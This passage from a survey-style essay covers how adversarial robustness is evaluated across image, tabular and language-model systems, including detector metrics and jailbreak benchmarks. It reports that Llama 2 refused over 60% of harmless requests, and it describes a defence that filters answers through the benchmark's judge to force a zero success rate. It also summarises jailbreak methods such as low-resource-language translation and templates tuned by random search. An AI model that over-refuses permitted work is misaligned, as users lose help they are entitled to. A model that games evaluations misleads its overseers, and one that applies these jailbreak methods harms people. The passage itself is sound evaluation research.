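This can give the opposite result to a worst-case test. The cat picture in the earlier linear classifier example fails the worst-case test because the best attack makes the classifier label it "dog". But random noise of the same size would have to move the score almost 30 times further than it typically does to change the label, so the picture's probabilistic robustness is practically 100%.

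In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues compared adversarial training with methods designed specifically to improve probabilistic robustness, using 229 trained models, seven datasets and ten network architectures. In most cases, adversarial training did better on both adversarial and probabilistic robustness, but it had lower clean accuracy and a larger gap between training and test performance than the specialised methods.

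Zhang and colleagues argue that the probabilistic measure is more practical because many applications only need the risk of failure to stay below an acceptable level. That makes sense for random faults if the chosen distribution resembles the disturbances the system will meet. The measure cannot replace a worst-case test when someone is searching for the rare failures.

### Why a norm means little for a table

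Banks, hospitals and network monitors often store their data in tables, with a column for each attribute. A loan application might describe an applicant who is 41 and employed, and who owes 150,000 on a mortgage and 5,000 on cards, for a total debt of 155,000. An attack designed for images might shift every column by 3% of its range. The applicant could then be 43.4 years old, 97% employed and 3% unemployed, with a total debt that no longer equals the mortgage and card debts combined. Simple validation software would reject the record before it reached the model.

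*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* divides the rules that such an attack breaks into three kinds:

- mutability constraints, which fix the columns that an attacker cannot change, such as date of birth;
- structural constraints, which set the permitted type and range of each column, such as whole numbers for age;
- dependencies between columns, such as total debt being the sum of mortgage and card debt.

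Of the 53 studies reviewed, 33 respected mutability constraints, 38 respected structural ones and 28 respected dependencies. Only 13 respected all three.

A record can obey every rule and still be a poor adversarial example. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one attribute, but it may make the applicant a worse risk, so the model may be right to reject the loan. Measuring the change with a norm doesn't reveal this problem. When each category has its own column containing 0 or 1, every switch between categories has the same ℓ2 size, √2, whether it turns a teacher into a nurse or an employed person into an unemployed one.

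Only six of the 53 studies explicitly tried to preserve the true label. In a 2022 paper discussed in the review, Kireev and colleagues argue that this requirement can be counterproductive for tabular data, because an attacker who gets the desired decision with a feasible record is a threat even if the true label has changed. That is a sensible way to assess the security of a whole system, but a test of the model still needs the correct label, because the model has made no mistake if the changed record deserves the new decision.

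### Tests built for tables

Attacks on tabular data are hard to compare because only 21 of the 61 in the review have public code. The 53 studies also used 61 different datasets.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) assembled a shared test, *TabularBench*, but found only five public, real-world datasets with two possible labels and clear relationships between columns. In the phishing data, for example, a hostname cannot be longer than the whole web address. In the network-traffic data, the attacker cannot reduce the number of connections, and no packet can exceed 1,500 bytes.

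Their test first runs a gradient attack that penalises broken constraints, then runs a slower genetic search on the records where that attack fails. Any altered record that breaks a constraint counts as a failed attack. The table gives the range of results for five neural-network architectures after ordinary training.

| Dataset | Columns | Constraints | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
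| Botnet traffic | 756 | 360 | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% |
| Loans | 28 | 9 | 66.4–69.5% | 0.0–53.6% |
| Malware | 24,222 | 7 | 93.0–99.0% | 93.0–97.0% |
| Phishing addresses | 63 | 14 | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9–58.0% |
| Survival in intensive care | 186 | 31 | 72.3–79.8% | 5.3–60.9% |

(The paper's appendix gives different figures for the loan data, with 47 columns and 10 constraints.)

Models with almost the same clean accuracy can differ widely in robustness, so clean accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between them. Adversarial training often made models much more robust. It raised one loan model's robust accuracy from 7.9% to 70.3% and slightly improved its clean accuracy, but another loan model's clean accuracy fell from 66.4% to 15.6%.

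The high scores on malware do not show that malware detection is solved. Simonetto and colleagues set the attack's ℓ2 budget at 0.5 and acknowledge that nobody has validated such distances for tabular data against human judgement. They also attack only records from the class that matters most, such as phishing addresses or malware. A model that labelled everything as malware would score 100% on that class, so readers also need the false alarm rate to interpret robust accuracy.

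Simonetto and colleagues found that, across their datasets, a model's robustness to attacks that ignore the constraints poorly predicted its robustness to attacks that satisfy them. The two kinds of robustness were unrelated after ordinary training.

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, show that an attack unsuited to the data can give misleading results. They used 1,000 records with four attributes each to test a decision-tree model that classified network traffic with 99.74% accuracy. An image attack called HopSkipJump changed the model's answer on 81.8% of records, but it put values as high as 247,739 into columns that can only contain 0 or 1.

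Silva and colleagues discount results according to how far the altered records lie from the originals. They set a threshold T, based on typical values in the data, and let x be the distance beyond it. When x is greater than T, they multiply the attack's success rate by

T / (20 × (x − T/2)).

HopSkipJump's altered records lay at a distance of 147.22, and subtracting the T of 4.03 gives an x of 143.19. The resulting multiplier of about 0.0014 reduces the attack's success rate from 81.8% to 0.12%. A version of the attack that restored valid categories and whole numbers succeeded on 42.9% of records, with no reduction. A2PM, an attack designed for tables, succeeded on 89.2% in under a fifth of a second.

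An unsuitable attack can therefore make a model look either weaker or safer than it is. Counting the impossible records as successes exaggerates what HopSkipJump could achieve in practice, while discounting them without trying a better attack makes the model look safe. On Silva and colleagues' scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 73 ("robust") in the worst case against the image attacks, but 13 ("not robust") against attacks that respected the format of the data.

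The average score against those better attacks was 65, but this figure depends on which attacks the tester includes. One of the four never changed an answer, which raised the average. The overall score also includes the model's drop in accuracy, which Silva and colleagues do not discount. That drop accounts for almost all of the 27 points lost to the image attacks, so impossible records still affect the result.

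The experiment used one model and one dataset, and its validity checks did not cover dependencies between attributes. It also did not check whether the altered records still described a working intrusion. Changing a connection's protocol might evade the detector but also make the attack harmless.

### What a better dataset would contain

A better image dataset would come with a procedure for checking labels after an attack. People outside the research team should label a random sample of the attacked images, including those the model classifies correctly. If about 10% are invalid, just under 900 images would be enough to estimate that share to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The check would have to be repeated for each model, which makes it expensive, but it could be limited to models near the top of the leaderboard.

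A tabular dataset should include its constraints in a form that software can check, as TabularBench does, and list the columns an attacker can control. Some uses also need a test of whether the altered input still serves the attacker's purpose. For malware, that means running the altered program to see whether it still causes harm.

The dataset should also specify several threat models and give a separate result for each, since an average can hide an attack that defeats the model completely. Random failures should be reported separately too. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Dai and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks for the standard norms to make 180 attacks per model feasible, and they still found that large networks and ImageNet took too much computation to include.

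Researchers should release their altered inputs along with their attack code, so that others could check the labels and constraints without rerunning the attacks. Silva and colleagues published all their altered inputs. Bartoldson and colleagues put a subset of their images into an online quiz and offered more on request.

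## What would a standard dataset for attack detection have to contain?

Unlike a dataset for testing classifiers, a dataset for testing detectors needs attacked inputs as well as clean ones. It also needs to include the classifier that the attacks target, because an altered image may fool one model and not another. Finally, it needs some way to test the detector against attackers who know about it, which no fixed set of images can provide. No such dataset is in wide use, so most researchers make their own.

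Researchers testing a detector usually start with a small image set such as CIFAR-10 and a classifier trained on it. They run several published attacks on the classifier, train the detector on some of the attacked and clean images, and test it on the rest. For example, *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) tested a detector on 9,339 clean and 7,995 attacked CIFAR-10 images. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) used 70% of its images for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

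### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Two rates describe the result:

true positive rate = attacked inputs flagged / all attacked inputs

false positive rate = clean inputs flagged / all clean inputs

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve, and researchers often report only the area under it (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

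Accuracy alone is a poor summary of a detector's performance. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, point out that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful or entirely useless. Suppose half the test images are attacked. A detector that catches a fifth of the attacks and raises no false alarms is right 60% of the time. A detector that catches every attack but also flags 80% of the clean images has the same accuracy.

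The AUC can also be misleading, because it averages over all thresholds, including those with unacceptably high false positive rates. A stripped-down version of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector had an AUC of 94.7% but caught only 74.1% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) tested a detector that uses a graph of the classifier's internal activity. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 89% of attacks from one of AutoAttack's components and 91% of those from the fast gradient sign method, even though its AUC was slightly higher for the first (99.68%) than for the second (99.45%).

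These figures come from 200 clean and 200 attacked test images per attack, so a false positive rate of 1% means the detector wrongly flagged two clean images. A detector that raised no false alarms on 200 clean images could still have an actual false positive rate as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence).

### When attacks are rare

Test sets often contain about as many attacked inputs as clean ones, but in most real systems attacks are probably much rarer. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs. A million inputs then include 100 attacks and 999,900 clean inputs. The detector raises 95 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so 0.94% of its alerts are real. On a test set with equal numbers of attacked and clean inputs, 99% of the same detector's alerts would be real.

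In general, if π is the share of inputs that are attacks, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

share of alerts that are real = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

In this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 for half the alerts to be real. Whether that is necessary depends on what happens after an alert. If the system only runs a slower automatic check, 10,000 false alarms in a million inputs may be acceptable. If a person spends a minute on each alert, reviewing them all takes 168 hours.

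A standard dataset needs many more clean inputs than attacked ones. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean inputs with no false alarms. CIFAR-10's test set has only 10,000 images. The clean inputs should also include the blurred, noisy and badly lit pictures that honest users send, since a detector may have learned to flag any unusual image.

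### Why home-made results cannot be compared

Perturbation budgets vary widely. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 on CIFAR-10, or about 10/255. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, tested their theory at budgets from 2/255 to 8/255. Ben Hmida and Khan allowed up to 0.3 in NeuroTrace, almost ten times the usual 8/255. Larger changes are generally easier to detect, as Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) found in *MEAD* with five published detectors. NeuroTrace's high scores are therefore weak evidence that attacks at 8/255 can be detected.

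The attacked models also differ. NeuroTrace's image tests use a ResNet-20, while *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) uses a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet in its main comparison. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked models that match images with text descriptions. For one of these models, they also tried a very simple detector that flags an image when the classifier's confidence is low. Against PGD, its AUC was 67% on STL-10, another small photograph collection, and 99% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The new detector scored 98% on both, so it looks like a large advance over the simple detector on STL-10 but slightly worse on Tiny-ImageNet.

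Even the attacker's choice of loss can reverse which of two detectors performs better. Granese and colleagues tested feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's answers before and after simplifying the image, and LID, which examines how an image's neighbours are spread out inside the network. They attacked CIFAR-10 images under the ℓ1 norm. When the attack maximised cross-entropy, feature squeezing had an average AUC of 92.8% and LID had 69.6%. When the attack pushed images towards the region where the classifier is least certain, feature squeezing fell to 73.5% and LID rose to 88.9%. A researcher who tested with only one of these losses would choose the worse detector for the other.

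A detector's measured true positive rate also depends on whether the tester counts failed attacks. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on 60% of images, and a detector flags 95% of those but only 40% of the altered images that the classifier still gets right. Its true positive rate is 95% if the tester drops the failed attacks and 73% if the tester keeps them. *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis* (2020) calls it standard practice to keep only pairs in which the classifier gets the clean image right and the attacked image wrong. This is sensible for measuring missed attacks, but it also removes the clean images that the classifier gets wrong, where false alarms may be most common. A shared dataset could keep every image and mark which attacks succeeded, so that testers could report both rates.

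Granese and colleagues also proposed a stricter way of counting. They attack each image in several ways, drop the failures, and count the image as detected only if the detector catches every successful version. This reflects the threat from an attacker who can try several methods and send whichever works. If a detector caught 95% of each of ten attacks, and its misses were independent, it would catch all ten versions of only 60% of images. In a test where the attackers knew nothing about the detectors, the best of the five detectors on CIFAR-10 had an average AUC of 71.8% under the stricter rule. To catch 95% of attacked images, it would have had to flag 66% of the clean ones.

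### Stored attacks and attackers who adapt

The people who made the images in a fixed dataset were trying to fool a classifier, and had no reason to evade a detector that might not have existed yet. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. The best such image differs from one detector to the next, so a test that includes these attackers has to generate new images for each detector and is no longer a fixed dataset.

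Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector had an AUC of about 99% against ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10 and 82.4% when the attack also took the detector into account. The second test used a separate protocol, so the change in attack may not explain the whole drop. They also compared their detector with four older ones, generating separate attacked images for each. This made the comparison fair in the sense that every detector faced an attack designed for it, but downloading the images would not be enough to repeat the comparison on a sixth detector.

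A stored collection of attacks can still serve as a minimum test. If a detector misses attacks that weren't designed to evade it, an attacker has no need to adapt. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning in *RAID* to a related task, telling AI-generated images from real ones. They altered images to fool seven detectors at once, so that many of the changes would also fool other detectors. They call this a "necessary, not sufficient" test, because a detector that fails it is not robust, but one that passes may not be robust either.

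A standard attack procedure would go further by running the same attacks afresh on each submitted detector, as AutoAttack does for classifiers. Carlini and Wagner describe the basic step. The attacker writes a single function that is lowest when an image fools the classifier and the detector treats it as natural, then minimises that function with a strong iterative attack. This requires the detector's code, which was unavailable for seven of the ten detectors they examined.

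The procedure would also need attacks that work without gradients. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) tested a decision-tree model that detects phishing addresses. The model's average accuracy across a range of budgets was 0.98 under an attack that estimates gradients but 0.36 under Square Attack, because the trees' stepped output masked the gradients. A detector built from decision trees could pass a gradient-based test for the same reason.

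Such a procedure would take a long time with slow detectors. Ben Hmida and Khan report about 16 seconds to extract the graph for one CIFAR-10 image, so the 5,000 queries that AutoAttack allows Square Attack would take around 22 hours per image. (Elsewhere they give 15–25 milliseconds, which would cut this to about two minutes.) The organisers would also have to decide which parts of a detector may stay secret. Kaul and colleagues' detector uses secret bits to choose whether to round each pixel up or down to a nearby prime number, and its score would mean something different depending on whether the attacker knows those bits.

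Open challenges could bring in attacks that no fixed procedure includes. In each round, developers would submit detectors, outsiders would have a set time to evade them, and the organisers would add the successful inputs to the stored collection. Fidel and colleagues suggested continuously updating a store of attacks, much as antivirus companies collect malware. Scores from different rounds would be comparable only if the organisers reran the older detectors each time, and someone would have to fund that work for years.

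### The collections that exist

Several groups have published attacked inputs, though not always for testing attack detectors. *NeuroTrace* and *RAID* both come with public datasets. *MetaAdvDet* (2019) came with an earlier image collection, and *PRAT* (Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) introduced another for identifying which attack produced a given image. For malware, *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) altered real Windows programs so that a classifier would label them harmless.

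| Source | Contents | Attacks | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *MetaAdvDet* | CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images | 15, on three networks | Detecting attacks |
| Ambati and colleagues | More than 180,000 attacked ImageNet images | 13, on three networks | Identifying the attack |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | 216,000 attacked images, plus 24,000 originals | Three, at three budgets | Testing detectors of AI-generated images |
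| Ben Hmida and Khan | Graphs of network activity; 2,000 per CIFAR-10 attack | Six on images, two on malware | Detecting attacks |
| Košťál and Jureček | 44,347 altered programs labelled by family and 33,596 by type | Five generators | Training and testing malware classifiers |

None of these is a common standard. In 2022, Granese and colleagues knew of no equivalent of RobustBench for detectors. In 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far still tested their detector on attacks they had generated themselves, as did Ben Hmida and Khan.

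The 2019 and 2023 image collections are also out of date, since neither includes AutoAttack. Four of Ambati and colleagues' 13 attacks are Gaussian noise, blur, salt-and-pepper noise and reduced contrast, so a detector trained to flag everything in their collection might also flag an honest user's blurred photograph. NeuroTrace is recent, but it stores graphs of one network's activity, which are of little use to a detector that takes images as input.

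Košťál and Jureček's malware collection is large and comes with detailed records, including each program's score from EMBER, a widely used malware classifier. EMBER failed to flag 98.35% of the altered programs in the family-labelled set, but it had detected only 42.1% of the source programs before alteration, which means the attack may not have caused many of the evasions. Users can filter these out with the recorded scores, but they cannot apply Granese and colleagues' stricter count because the collection keeps at most one altered version of each program.

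The same paper describes a different kind of malware test in EMBER2024, a dataset covering 3.2 million labelled files. It includes a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that initially evaded every antivirus product on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many such products. EMBER2024's classifier detects 94.48% of malware in the ordinary test set at a 1% false positive rate, and far less in the challenge set. However, there is no record of whether anyone altered the challenge files to fool a machine-learning model.

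For network traffic, researchers mostly make adversarial examples themselves by altering ordinary datasets. Rajhans and Khawarev drew on HIKARI-2021, which has 555,278 traffic records, and NF-ToN-IoT, which has 1,157,994. Both datasets label network intrusions as attacks, but a detector of adversarial examples needs intrusions altered to evade a classifier. AURORA, software by Silva and colleagues, offers a shared way to make them. It runs five attack methods and requires each to attempt every record and keep the records in their original order, so that testers can compare the methods record by record.

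The same problem affects detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared six published systems and found no common test. One evaluation used manual testing of a single server, and another used 70,448 generated records.

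## Can tests for language models be standardised?

A standard test for image classifiers can fix the perturbation budget, the attacks and the correct labels in advance. Researchers have not agreed on an equivalent for language models. Most of their tests concern jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce content it would normally refuse to produce. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, defend against and evaluate than small changes to pixels. The 2026 conference version is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

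### Why text is harder than pixels

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong. Success is harder to define for a chatbot, which has no single task and whose developer wants it to be "helpful" and "harmless", terms that no formula defines. People can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Even when they agree on the principle, a non-expert may be unable to tell whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work.

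There is also no natural limit on the input. In image tests, the right answer depends on the picture, so the perturbation budget rules out replacing a cat with a dog, which would prove nothing. A language model, however, should refuse to explain how to build a weapon whatever the prompt, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything. This allows some attacks that reveal no new weakness, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful passage, but researchers have not agreed which ones to exclude. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. This would be pointless in an image test, since the attacker could train the classifier to be wrong. But someone who wants harmful information may not care if retraining damages the model's other abilities.

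Language models are harder to defend than image classifiers, partly because strong attacks on them are harder to find. PGD changes an input gradually to raise a clearly defined loss, but text is made of separate tokens (words or parts of words), and there is no loss function for harm. Automated attacks therefore use a substitute goal, such as making the model begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still find stronger attacks than these programs do, though the 2024 study they cite may be out of date. If developers can't find the worst attacks automatically, they can't train against them as Mądry and colleagues did with images. They also can't certify a model's robustness without a bounded set of inputs for the certificate to cover.

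Tests are also hard to standardise because many important models are closed, and their owners update them without notice. A researcher who repeats an experiment a month later may be testing a different model, or the same model behind a new filter. The test must also measure usefulness, because a model that refuses every request would get a perfect safety score without being useful.

### What HarmBench and JailbreakBench fix

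Many early papers used AdvBench, a 2023 collection of 520 harmful instructions, and reported an attack success rate, the share of requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer. AdvBench contains so many duplicates and near-duplicates that researchers often use a subset of 50 requests chosen to avoid them. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) criticise many existing sets for containing duplicates or asking for things that no model could do. Duplicates make the success rate count the same weakness more than once, and an attack cannot really succeed on an impossible request.

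In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found two other faults. Some requests were dual-use, such as writing encryption software, which developers have good reasons to allow. Others asked for information that was easy to find. One team member searched Google and found what was requested in half of 20 random items from AdvBench, but in none of 20 items from the part of HarmBench that supplies background material with each request. These samples are small, and zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 14%.

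HarmBench has 510 harmful requests, 110 of which come with an image. It reserves 410 for testing, and developers may not tune their attacks or defences on those. The procedure has three steps: the attack turns each request into one or more prompts, the model answers them, and a classifier decides whether each answer counts as a success. In symbols, the success rate for a request y is

attack success rate = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

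where x₁ to x_N are the prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and c is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. An answer counts if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote doesn't work. This stops a model from looking safe because it is incompetent. HarmBench also fixes the answer length at 512 tokens, since Mazeika and colleagues found that length alone could change success rates by up to 30% under older scoring methods.

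With these settings fixed, the team compared 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. No attack worked on every model, and no model resisted every attack. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones from the same family. The team also adversarially trained a model against one automated attack. That attack succeeded 5.9% of the time on the trained model, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B, a model known for refusing. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike the one used in training, much as image models trained for one norm can fail under another.

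JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful requests, and it pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic. It stores the attack prompts, the model's answers, the judge's verdicts and the number of queries used. Its leaderboard is built on RobustBench's code. Unlike HarmBench, it doesn't fix how each attack is implemented, because an adaptive attack has to change with the defence.

The first results show why that freedom matters. On Llama 2 7B, two well-known automated attacks succeeded on 0% and 3% of requests, while a hand-written template improved by random search succeeded on 90%. A tester who ran only the first two attacks would have called the model robust. Llama 2 also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, so some of its apparent safety came from refusing too much.

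### When a model is the judge

Early papers counted an answer as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. Most researchers now use another language model as the judge. Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 pairs of prompts and answers, using the majority vote of three experts as the correct verdict. A false positive is a harmless answer judged harmful, and a false negative is the reverse.

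| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

HarmBench's classifier had outperformed all the other judges tested on HarmBench's own validation data, but here it flagged many harmless answers as harmful. A judge validated on one set of answers may therefore do much worse on another.

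Even the best judge in the table can badly inflate an attack's measured success rate when the attacker gets several tries. Suppose an attack produces ten harmless answers to a request, and the benchmark counts the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. If the judge has a false positive rate of 11.6% and its errors are independent, the chance of a false success is 1 − 0.884¹⁰, or about 71%.

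In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attack's success rate depends on the choice of judge. They ran eight attacks on three small models, using the 50-request AdvBench subset. Translating requests into languages with little training data had a success rate of 96.0% under the refusal-phrase test, 62.7% under a trained classifier, and 2.7% under a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. This attack ranked first under two judges and last under the third. When the team read 50 of the answers, they found that 31 neither refused nor helped, but just translated the request back into English.

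The number of attempts also affected the rankings. When one attack was limited to a single answer and another could produce up to 25, the second led by 64% to 32%. When both could produce up to five, the first led by 66% to 16%, although this change also reduced the number of separate searches the second attack ran. The language-model judge had not been independently validated in this setting, and two of the attacks used the same model as a helper. The experiment therefore shows that the rankings are unstable, but not which ranking is right.

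An attack strong enough to manipulate the target model may also produce answers that mislead the judge into labelling harmful answers harmless, or the reverse. Rando and colleagues describe a defence that uses the judge as a filter and blocks every answer it labels harmful. The measured attack success rate is then necessarily zero, even if the judge misses some harmful answers. For this reason, JailbreakBench forbids submissions from using its judge. But the rule can't exclude a different filter that makes similar mistakes because it was trained on similar data.

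Some tests can avoid the problem. HarmBench checks for copyrighted text by comparing hashes, short codes computed from the text. In a prompt injection test, a simulated office can record whether the model sent the email the attacker wanted. These outcomes are as clear as a wrong label, so prompt injection may be easier to standardise than jailbreaks. However, somebody has to build a realistic simulation, and the attacker can still write any text.

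### The benchmarks in 2026

Older test sets and models remain in use. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tests on all 520 AdvBench instructions, along with HarmBench and two other sets. Nguyen and colleagues' experiments from October 2026 include the models Llama 2 and Vicuna, both from 2023.

The most ambitious new test comes from MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests in 11 categories to eight open-weight models, first as written and then rewritten using known attacks. The "resilience gap" is the drop in the share of safe answers between the original and rewritten requests. On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. For violent crime they rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, though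 the first figure is only three answers out of 192.

Three of the five large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. They may have recognised the attacks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or answered in a form that the judge couldn't read. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which. They also chose the attack settings that worked best on three other or smaller models, one of which was in the test, and did not adapt the attacks to each model. A small difference between results with and without attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a determined attacker.

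The judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. On answers labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. These rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole, so researchers can't use them to correct its scores. A judge with a 37.9% false positive rate would flag about 38% of answers even if all of them were safe, but this one flagged only 18.65% under attack. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to rank models against a fixed reference.

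They are also less open than JailbreakBench, because only authorised reviewers can see the attack prompts and the judge's configuration. If these were public, developers could train on the prompts or tune their models to score well with the judge, and criminals could reuse the attacks. But keeping them private means that most outsiders can't check the results. RobustBench has less need for secrecy, because AutoAttack computes new images for every model and there is no fixed set of attacks to memorise.

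### Is the pessimism justified?

One reply to Rando and colleagues is that the problems look harder because researchers are now studying real ones. Pixel budgets were always a simplification. Researchers could simplify text attacks in a similar way, for example by letting the attacker add only a fixed number of words, but most have preferred to study attackers as they are. Rando and colleagues accept that this work has value when the harm is clear. For scientific progress, though, they recommend narrow, exactly defined problems, because a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving broader ones.

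Another reply is that jailbreaks may be easier to stop than adversarial images. A classifier has to recognise guacamole when it is there and never apply that label to a picture of a cat, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain content in every context. But the same content can take many forms, and an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Attackers have also got past several defences that check a model's internal activations for warning signs, and a proof discussed later establishes limits on what any finite set of guardrails can achieve.

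Perhaps, then, it is enough to make failure unlikely. Companies already combine trained refusals with filters and monitoring, and Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users. But a low failure rate per attempt can add up. If each attempt has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without any attack, and their strictest judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A company that hosts its own model can limit attempts or close accounts, so probabilistic protection is more plausible for its model than for one that anyone can download. Whether such protection is enough also depends on how much damage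 a single success can do.

Newer models seem harder to attack than older ones, and Rando and colleagues concede that average-case safety may be improving. The results from Nguyen and from MLCommons support their criticisms of evaluation. The stronger claim in their 2026 title is harder to support, because such unreliable tests can neither prove progress nor rule it out.

### What official documents settle

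On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (SP 2400-102), open for comment until 18 December. It succeeds the AI 100-2 series, which includes the 2025 taxonomy described earlier. The draft includes a glossary and concentrates on agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as produce text. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur.

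Shared terms would help standardise tests. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some published success rates, partly because "success" meant not refusing in one paper, trying to answer in another, and giving a harmful answer in a third. But even with a glossary, researchers would still have to decide which of these a benchmark should count as success and how many attempts to allow. NIST intends its taxonomy to inform later standards and guides for assessing security, but the taxonomy itself does not set a test or a pass mark.

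Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. It names adversarial examples and data poisoning among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. It doesn't specify a perturbation budget, an attack to test with or a minimum score, and leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

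The technical detail is supposed to come from standards written by the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU has formally recognised these standards, a provider that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The work fell behind schedule, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for most systems.

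A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically high-risk under the EU AI Act, so Article 15 may not apply to it. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, but the Act does not name any.

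## Do adversarial examples come from the data or from high-dimensional geometry?

Benchmark scores measure how often attacks succeed, but they don't explain why small changes to an image can fool a network. One explanation is that networks behave too much like linear models. Another is that networks learn predictive patterns in the data that people cannot see. A third, geometric explanation is that images have so many dimensions that nearly every correctly classified image may lie close to a misclassified one. The data explanation has the best experimental support so far, though it does not explain every adversarial example.

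### Are networks too linear?

In the earlier example of a linear classifier, 3,072 tiny changes added up to a wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the same thing happens in deep networks because designers build them from nearly linear components, which are easy to train. The fast gradient sign method relies on this idea, and in a single step it made one network misclassify 87.15% of images from a rescaled version of CIFAR-10.

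*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions within which the output is exactly linear. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its attacked version would lie in the same region. The paper found that they lay in different regions, and that a path in the attack direction crossed more regions than one in a random direction. These results refute the strict version, but the output could still be roughly linear if its slope changed little between regions.

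Linearity also does not easily explain why PGD outperforms a single-step attack, since one step is already the best attack on a linear model. Nor does it explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves pointed out that a deep network, unlike a shallow linear model, can at least represent a robust function.

### Useful patterns that break easily

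Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers learn any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that a tiny change can reverse. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the animal looks. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, and features scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1,

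usefulness = average of y · f(x)

robust usefulness = average of [ minimum over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ].

A useful but non-robust feature has a positive value in the first formula and a negative one in the second. For example, if a feature's usefulness is 0.3 and an attacker can shift the feature's value by 0.5 on every image, its robust usefulness is −0.2.

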